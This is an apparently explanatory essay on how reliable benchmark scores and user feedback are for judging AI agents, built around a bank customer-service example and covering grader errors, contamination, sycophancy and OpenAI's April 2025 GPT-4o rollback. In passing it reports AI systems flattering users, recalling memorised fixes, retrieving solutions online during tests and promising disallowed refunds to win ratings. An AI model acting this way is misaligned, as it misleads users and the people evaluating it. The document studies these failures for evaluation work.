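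The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. But when all three runs gave identical results, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, it rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one interpretation. In all, it wrongly marked eight tasks as failed, and a ninth had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

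Nobody had noticed the rounding problem when the suite was new because the best agents scored around 20%, and few of them got far enough for it to matter. A grader's mistakes can go unnoticed until agents improve, and then be mistaken for the limit of their ability.

The harness accounted for 36 of the 53 points, a much larger effect than in AlphaEval. The effect also varied by model, with the older Opus 4.1 scoring almost ten points higher in the original harness.

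SWE-bench Verified was checked more than most suites. Each task comes from a real problem in open-source software, and the agent's code counts as correct if it passes the tests written for the original fix. To create the suite in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

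Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct code. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description mentions one bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two more. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the suite, and any flawed problems among the other 362 would add to that.

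OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the suite's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must have passed some of the broken ones too, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the fix.

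Wider audits suggest that these suites aren't unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 suites. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, in 20.6% of those for agents and in 38.4% of those for professional work. But the model makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and in a separate check the model found only 14 of 21 known faults. The true rates could be somewhat lower or higher, but they are not negligible.

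How often a verdict is wrong seems to depend a good deal on how the grader works. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reexamined 150 trials that five suites had recorded as failures, with people reviewing every case on which two language models disagreed. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts to be wrong. The figure was 21.7% in WebArena, where graders compare text, addresses and page contents. They found no wrong verdicts among the 24 trials from WorkArena, where code checks the records in a business system. That is encouraging for the bank, whose graders can also check a database, but 24 trials are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

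All 150 trials in the audit were recorded failures, so it could not find cases in which a grader passed bad work. τ-bench, the source of the shop tasks, once made that mistake by counting empty responses as successes, according to the CORE-Bench team. A grader can also fail correct work when an agent finds a solution the test writer didn't anticipate. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader failed it. Anthropic therefore doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The bank's team should read the passes too, since nobody will complain about those before launch.

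### Do the tasks resemble the work?

A grader can apply its criteria perfectly even when they leave out much of what the job requires. *SWE-Serve* was designed to address this problem. Its tasks come from SGLang, open-source software that companies use to run language models for their users. For 19 of the tasks, the tests include starting a real server, loading a model and sending it requests. Williams and colleagues scored 627 pieces of code from eleven models on those tasks. Without the live-server tests, 69.4% passed, but only 45.9% passed the full set. About a third of the code that passed all the other tests therefore failed the live-server tests.

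Removing any tests will raise a pass rate, so the researchers also compared removing the live-server tests with removing an equal number of other tests, on the 12 tasks where this was possible. Removing the live-server tests turned an average of 16.1 failures into passes, compared with 8.0 for the other tests. This raised the pass rate by only 2.1 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.3. The large gap is real, but there is weaker evidence that live-server tests catch more failures than an equal number of other tests. At the bank, a live-system test might check that the actual card system accepts a request for a replacement card, since the agent could write the right record in a test database but use a format that the card system rejects.

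Some requirements are hard to put into any automatic test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept 296 pieces of code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each piece of code. They approved only 68% of the human solutions.

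METR treated that 68% as a perfect score to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. On that scale, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the original problem.

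This doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable work, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. The maintainers covered only three projects, and the models are now more than a year old. But the gap is large enough to affect which agent someone chooses, as well as each agent's score. GPT-5's code was of considerably lower quality than code from Anthropic's models, and a grader that only runs tests would not penalise it for that.

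A team can respond by making the grader apply more of the standards human reviewers use. For the FrontierCode suite, more than 20 maintainers defined what they would accept in their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which sells a programming agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the suite passes bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

Contamination also makes a suite less realistic. It occurs when a model has already seen the tasks or answers, usually in its training data, so a good score may reflect memory. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact code change when given only a task's identifying number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI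 had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced that parameter.

Agents can also look up answers during the test. In a pilot of *SWE-Serve* with web access, all three models tested retrieved the project's own solutions, so the final version blocked the sites hosting them. A bank's private suite is safer from both problems, but Dong and colleagues warn that a company's answers can end up in the documents its agent searches, or in logs that the company later uses for training.

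Suites also lose value as agents improve. A suite is saturated when the best agents pass nearly every task that can be passed, so their scores barely differ. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Saturation can also hide progress on harder work. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests were single-step problems, while the model had improved mainly on longer ones. Qodo then built harder tests. The old tasks remain useful as regression tests, where the team wants a score near 100%.

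Finally, a test suite can become less reliable over time even if nobody changes it. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failures from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and found that five came from tasks that had stopped working, for instance because a search site had closed or begun to require visitors to prove they were human. Repairing a suite, however, means that scores from before and after are no longer comparable. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, upgraded its software for running SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now shows only results from the new version by default.

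A bank's rules will go out of date faster than most. If the bank changes the conditions for freezing a card, every test written for the old conditions will fail an agent that follows the new ones. Somebody has to update the tests along with the policy, then rerun the old agent to get a new baseline.

### What a suite does well

Many of these faults do less harm when the bank compares two versions of its own agent. A broken task that both versions fail lowers both scores equally, and so does a grader that is slightly too strict. The comparison is less reliable when a flaw affects one version more than the other, as the rounding problem in CORE-Bench did with stronger agents. The suite also gives every version the same requests, starting database and rules, which real use does not, because customers' cases change from week to week.

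A fixed test suite can also run after every change. Meta's 574 runs took place over 52 days, or about 11 a day. The bank's 50 tasks, at ten trials each, come to 500 trials, as many cases as its customers raise in two and a half weeks. Anthropic estimates that when a new model comes out, a team with a suite can upgrade in days, while a team without one needs weeks of testing.

Testing with a fixed suite also exposes no customers to the agent's mistakes. The bank can have a simulated thief try a hundred times to talk the agent into replacing someone else's card, and restore the database afterwards. Even an imprecise suite is useful for errors that would be expensive or illegal. If the agent replaces the card in 5 of 100 trials, the bank has a problem to fix, even if the exact failure rate is uncertain.

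## How far can feedback from real use be trusted?

Suppose the bank launches its agent and asks every customer for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a month and about 800 cases, it has 16 ratings, 5 positive and 11 negative. Perhaps 250 of the cases went well, and 2% of customers left a rating, whether happy or not. Or perhaps 640 went well, and 0.8% of satisfied customers and 6.9% of dissatisfied ones left a rating. Both explanations fit the 16 ratings, so the bank can't tell from them whether its agent handled about 31% of cases well or 80%.

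Live feedback comes from people with real problems, which no test suite can match. But every kind of live feedback depends on who responds, when they respond, and what they can see.

### Who clicks the buttons?

Very few users rate an assistant's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house programming assistant. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing roughly 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 of those turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 2% of conversations received any rating, which is the rate assumed for the bank.

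Users who leave ratings tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience, more often a bad one. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, while the estimated true quality was 83%. The 83% comes from an earlier description of their own correction method, so it is not a measurement. Still, a gap that large doesn't require an extreme assumption. If q is the share of cases that went well, and satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates r₊ and r₋, the share of positive ratings is q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋). With q at 83%, dissatisfied users would have to respond about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones for the positive share to be 34%.

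Morandi and Viswanathan also ran a simulation, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They made the chance of a user leaving a rating depend on the topic and on whether the user was satisfied. The average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Because the size of these errors depends on the response rates they chose, the simulation shows that large errors are possible but gives little evidence of their usual size.

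### Does a high rating mean the work was right?

If every customer clicked, it would fix the problem of who responds, but customers can only rate what they can see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with simulated customers in τ²-bench, who see the conversation but not the database. A separate model read each customer's reaction and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. It read the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The agents ran on very small models, and a better agent would fail less and so receive fewer undeserved thanks, but the bank's customers can't see its database either.

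People also miss mistakes in the output they are rating. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated comments that a language model had written on their physics solutions. Two human raters found the comments wrong in 13 of 64 cases, but only two students mentioned an error. On one problem, students gave correct comments an average of 4.3 out of 5 for correctness and incorrect comments 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine students had received incorrect comments, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

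Ratings also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should give its own judgment. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the model was right 81.9% of the time under the accuracy instructions, 59.6% with no added instructions and 8.7% under the strongly agreeable ones.

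About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss topics such as a four-day working week and half to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and the strongly agreeable version about the same as the baseline. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

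This shows that instructions which make a model more accurate under pressure can also make people like it less. A team that chose between versions by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one. The participants weren't rating the factual answers, though, so the result doesn't show that people mark down correct answers.

Other experiments suggest that moderate agreement gets the highest ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to affirming, then fell when the flattery became heavy. A team that relies on ratings would therefore probably notice heavy flattery, but it is less likely to notice an agent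 that is slightly too willing to agree with customers.

Approval can even go along with harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this got a thumbs-up more often than average. (The researchers could usually see only the potential for harm, because they didn't know what users did next.)

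### Edits, retries and silence

People give much more feedback through what they do and write than through ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled about a hundred real conversations and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the sentiment of each message. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, and this combined 8% was 13 times the share of turns that had a rating. The labels matched human judgment in 75% of a sample of 150.

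This feedback arrives within minutes and takes no extra effort from users, but it is hard to interpret. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents from more than 700 public projects. Programmers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. Even so, a language model scored 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or above out of 100 for overall success, and human annotators gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions. People often explain what they want by correcting the agent, so if the bank counted every "no, the other card" as a failure, it would badly underestimate its agent.

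Edits are ambiguous in the opposite direction, because a user who leaves an agent's work unchanged may have checked it and been happy with it, or may not have checked it. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions survived into the final version. The figure was 65.0% when the agent wrote practically all the code and 55.9% when a programmer and an agent shared the work. But the code from sessions where the agent wrote practically everything also introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Baumann and colleagues point out that higher survival may reflect less scrutiny, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the types of task also differed.

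Software that reads the feedback adds its own mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for cases where a developer pushed back. The model reported 29,896 cases, but a second pass rejected 46% of them for lack of evidence, often because the model had flagged behaviour that it classed as bad when the developer hadn't complained. The study also leaves out developers who threw the work away or fixed it by hand without saying so.

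The biggest problem with feedback may be that users often give no sign when something goes wrong, so a team that waits for complaints can miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

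The 79% figure needs careful interpretation because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so never had a chance to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The models were also old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts. Failure rates dropped from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them. The drop in failures is informative, but the share of failures that real users of current models would notice is still unknown.

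Users who do speak up can have trouble saying what is wrong. A participant in the interview study *Feedback by Design* (2026) said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". The bank's customers also don't know its rules, so they often can't tell whether the agent broke one.

### What do corrections add?

When users do explain what went wrong, their explanations can help a model fix its answer a lot more reliably. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve each answer with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and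 from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one.

A repeat of the experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These results are weaker evidence, because the grader checked whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The grader's verdicts also agreed poorly with human ones on the real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

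The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on an LLM judge alone. Among the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem. An LLM judge preferred that answer to the one written without the complaint in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. If a test suite uses such a judge, an improvement that customers asked for may not raise the score.

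Most complaints still need sorting, because only about 48% of the real ones applied to everyone who might ask the same question. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is useful to know about this user, but changing the recipe for everyone would be a mistake. At the bank, someone who knows the rules has to decide whether a customer who says "you should have waived the fee" has found a fault or wanted an exception.

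Experts can make that decision and supply the right action, but their time is expensive and they disagree. Tang and colleagues had two researchers independently label 100 of the problems from the coding sessions. In 92% of cases they agreed on whether the problem was resolved, in 71% on how severe it was, and in 65% on its cause. They were researchers reading records rather than bank staff reviewing cases, but two bank employees will probably also agree that a case ended badly more often than they agree on why. If so, the bank can count failures fairly reliably even when its team disagrees about whether to change the search, the instructions or the policy document. The maintainers in METR's code review were inconsistent too.

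How soon a correction arrives depends on how the agent's work is reviewed. In shadow mode, an employee corrects the agent's proposal before the customer sees it. If experts review only complaints, they make corrections days later and miss the failures that customers didn't notice.

### Measured outcomes and what people believe

The bank ultimately cares about outcomes, such as whether the replacement card arrived, whether the customer had to call again, and whether the bank lost money to fraud. It can record these without asking anyone for an opinion. But a disputed transaction can take weeks to settle, and by then the team may have changed the agent several times. Outcomes also depend on things other than the agent. A card can arrive late because of the post, and a customer may call again about something else.

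Continued use of a tool is a common outcome measure, and it has both problems. Nam and colleagues call it a lagging signal because it can show that a user was dissatisfied but not why. They compared developers' sentiment over four weeks with whether those developers returned in the next four. Those who left had been slightly more negative, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

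Asking people whether the agent helped would be easier, but a randomised study by METR shows how wrong their answers can be. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025.

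The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers logged their own hours, so the study also relied on self-reports. They could report how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how that compared with how long it would have taken otherwise, which they never saw. Users have to make the same comparison to answer a survey question such as "Did the agent save you time?"

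METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and newer tools, did not find the earlier slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the original programmers and 4% less among the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR considers these estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low, because people had begun to avoid working without AI. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers more likely to refuse.

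Even a randomised test with a measured outcome can give a wrong result if people choose whether to take part. Self-reports still have some value despite the study's findings. In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) describes surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since they are cheap and can cover questions that no other source can. The bank could reasonably ask its staff what the agent gets wrong, but it shouldn't ask them to estimate how many hours it saves.

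### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can fail as a measure of quality. In the best-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had used both offline tests and feedback from real users before the release.

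OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

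Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that when training uses several rewards, the model improves fastest on the one that is easiest to satisfy, and that user ratings were probably the easiest. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up in a chat window. His explanation is an interpretation, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

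Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a small number of users, comparing ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

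OpenAI released the model because its quantitative results were good, even though its testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals clearly showed a problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

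On May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, let volunteers try the model early and comment on it directly. It promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

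One lesson is that user approval and quality are different things. The A/B tests may well have measured approval correctly, because the users did like the model. Testing it on ten times as many people would only have given a more precise estimate of approval.

The other problem, that neither method tested for flattery, is easier to fix. A test can ask a factual question, have the user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in, as Naveed and Fain did. OpenAI could have run such a test before release. But it would only help with flattery, not with the next undesirable behavior that users happen to like.

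Live use exposed the problem within days, although the A/B tests had missed it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive, but Lambert describes a huge public backlash. A written complaint that the model praises everything is far more informative than a rating, so the case is evidence for reading what people write instead of relying on ratings.

### How feedback changes what it measures

Live feedback affects what it measures. The people who give it react to the agent, and the team then changes the agent in response to them.

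Feedback from real use can overstate how well an agent works because dissatisfied users leave and are no longer counted. Suppose the bank's agent regularly serves 100 customers, 70 of them well and 30 badly. If half of the badly served customers stop using it, 70 of the remaining 85 are well served, and the satisfaction rate rises from 70% to 82% even though the agent hasn't improved. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the average success score was 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and each of those sessions scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

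Users also change what they ask an agent to do as they learn what it does well. Some programmers in METR's second experiment said they now attempted different kinds of task that suited the AI. At the bank, customers who have had trouble disputing a transaction through the agent will phone instead next time, and the agent's success rate will rise because it gets easier requests. If customers instead come to trust a good agent and bring it harder problems, its ratings may fall while it improves. Comparing ratings from month to month is therefore risky even if the same share of people respond.

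The effect is strongest when a team uses ratings to improve the agent. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy doesn't allow. If the agent correctly refuses, the customer gives it 2 out of 5. If it promises the refund, the customer gives it 5, because they rate the chat when it ends, before they notice that the money hasn't arrived. Training on these ratings makes the agent more likely to promise the refund. The average rating then rises, and a team that also measures quality by ratings will conclude that the agent has improved. Even without training, a team that writes several versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the best ratings is selecting for the same behaviour.

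Kongsilp's experiments show that learning from undeserved approval can badly damage an agent. Each night, small models serving customers in a simulated shop learned from that day's apparently successful attempts. One version of the model that classified customers' reactions mistook polite customers who had given up for satisfied ones, and three of five agents collapsed after learning from those attempts on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, agents that learned from a higher share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81). Larger models may be less fragile, though undeserved approval also harmed GPT-4o, a large model.

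Users may also praise an agent for granting a request it should have refused. At the bank, a thief who talks the agent into replacing someone else's card has good reason to rate it highly. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

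### Remedies and their limits

The most useful remedy is to review cases chosen at random. Each week, the bank could draw 20 of its 200 cases and have an employee compare the transcript with the database and the policy. A case then has the same chance of review whether the customer complained, praised the agent or said nothing. This removes the bias that comes from who responds and catches failures that customers couldn't see. But reviewers make mistakes and disagree, a small sample will miss rare faults, and the sample can't include customers who have stopped using the agent.

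Some teams may prefer to correct the ratings statistically. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the best method grouped conversations by topic, estimated quality within each group and weighted each group by its share of all conversations. This reduced the error to between 4 and 13 percentage points, but it required a rough prior estimate of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that estimate, the statistical corrections were still off by 22 to 33 points, because the counts of positive and negative ratings are not enough to determine three unknowns: the true quality and the two response rates.

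The bank's 5 positive and 11 negative ratings fit a quality of 31% and one of 80% equally well, and the bank can't tell from the counts alone which is right. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore seem too optimistic in saying that a team can get the necessary information from the feedback itself. The bank would need another source for the response rates. With enough cases, its random reviews could supply them by showing how many customers with good and bad outcomes had left ratings.

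Measured outcomes can reveal failures that are invisible during the conversation. To separate the agent's effect from other causes, the bank can randomly assign customers to the agent or an employee and compare repeat calls or losses. It should count every customer in their assigned group, including those who gave up on the agent and phoned. Otherwise, the agent's results will look better when customers with the hardest cases give up on it. Random assignment doesn't make the results arrive sooner, and it leaves out customers who avoid the bank altogether.

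Using several signals is better than relying on one, provided that they fail for different reasons. A good rating, a polite farewell and a confident closing message can all occur even if the agent never sent a refund, whereas a check of the database would show whether it was sent. OpenAI had many favourable signals for GPT-4o, perhaps hundreds by Lambert's estimate, and still released a model that it had to withdraw.

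A team that combines signals also has to decide what to do when they conflict. Lambert thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, so they were likely to overrule the testers' unease. A team can decide in advance that some objections will stop a launch whatever the ratings are, as OpenAI did after the rollback. The bank might decide that if two experienced employees think the agent is behaving oddly, somebody reads 50 transcripts before more customers get the new version. Such a rule will sometimes delay a good update.

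## How much real use does it take to find a fault, and who is harmed meanwhile?

Even if every customer reported every failure immediately, the bank would still have to wait for the failures to happen. If a fault affects a share r of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At 200 cases a week, a common fault will appear within days, but a rare one could take years.

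| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it occurs in the first week | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Time at 200 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 | about a day |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 299 | a week and a half |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 2,995 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 29,956 | almost three years |

The same formula shows how much a clean record proves. If the bank has had n cases without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate r, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time, so (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983, to surgeons who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it hasn't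 yet harmed anyone.

After a clean first week, the bank's agent could still be failing in 1.5% of cases, or three a week. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 clean cases, or 15 weeks.

In practice it would take much longer, because a case counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. If employees check 20 random cases a week, they need 150 weeks to check 3,000. The count also restarts whenever the team changes the agent in a way that might introduce the fault. A team that updates its agent every month sees about 870 cases per version, so even if it checked them all, it could not rule out a fault rarer than about 1 in 290.

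The rule of three ignores anything the bank knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for combining the clean cases with earlier evidence. If experience with similar agents were worth 1,000 clean cases, for example, the bank would need only 2,000 more, or ten weeks. This is good advice in general, but it doesn't help much in a new domain, where the bank has little relevant experience. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can cause problems when people use it in further calculations. A bank that plans for a 1.5% failure rate after one clean week is expecting three failures a week when it has seen none.

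Test suites can find faults in rare situations much faster than real use can. A fault's rate in real use is the product of how often the situation arises and how often the agent then gets it wrong. Suppose one case in 200 involves a lost wallet, and the agent should cancel the card but freezes it instead one time in five. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so the bank needs 15 weeks of real use for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake once. A test can create the situation every time, so 14 trials give the same chance, provided somebody thinks to write that test.

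### Comparing two versions

Finding out whether a new version is better takes more cases than finding a single failure. The usual rule of thumb for an A/B test is that each version needs about 16σ²/δ² cases, where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023). The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is.

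For a failure rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). To distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 8%, the bank can take p as 9% and δ as 0.02. It then needs 16 × 0.09 × 0.91/0.0004, or about 3,300 cases per version. A single comparison of two versions therefore takes about 6,600 cases, or 33 weeks, and the team would probably want to make many changes in that time.

Larger improvements are much easier to detect. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 440 cases per version, or between four and five weeks of the bank's traffic. Comparing versions on rare faults this way is practically impossible. Showing that a change had halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 48,000 cases per version, or more than nine years of traffic.

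These figures assume that customers are split evenly between the two versions, which minimises the total number of cases needed. If the bank cautiously gives the new version to only 10% of customers, the comparison between 10% and 8% takes 91 weeks instead of 33. Software can make such tests easier to run, but it doesn't solve the bank's main problem, which is having too few customers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, now offers comparisons of agent versions on real traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

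So the bank can use A/B tests to check large changes, such as replacing the model, but it will have to judge most small ones by running both versions on the same test tasks.

### How many customers does a fault affect before anyone reports it?

All of this assumes that the team sees each failure when it happens. If customers instead report one failure in 20, the first report comes, on average, with the 20th failure. In about 5% of cases, the first 58 failures go unreported.

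On average, 20 customers experience a fault before one of them complains, however rare the fault is. A rarer fault just takes longer to reach that number. A fault in 10% of cases causes 20 failures in a week, one in 1% of cases takes ten weeks, and one in 0.1% of cases takes almost two years.

The bank can reduce that number by making failures easier to notice. If employees review 20 random cases out of 200 and recognise every failure they see, they have a one in ten chance of catching any given failure. Together with the customers' reports, this means someone notices about 14.5% of failures, so the average falls from 20 to about seven.

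A single report is also rarely enough to make a team investigate. Customers complain about many things that aren't the agent's fault, and those who complain aren't typical customers. Without the reviews, the average goes back up to 60 failures if the bank waits for three reports of the same problem.

### A routing fault at Anthropic in 2025

A large company doesn't have to wait long for failures, but it can still be slow to recognise them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the model for millions of users, not in the model itself.

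On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming option to handle much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to its own platforms on September 16.

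Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but some had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

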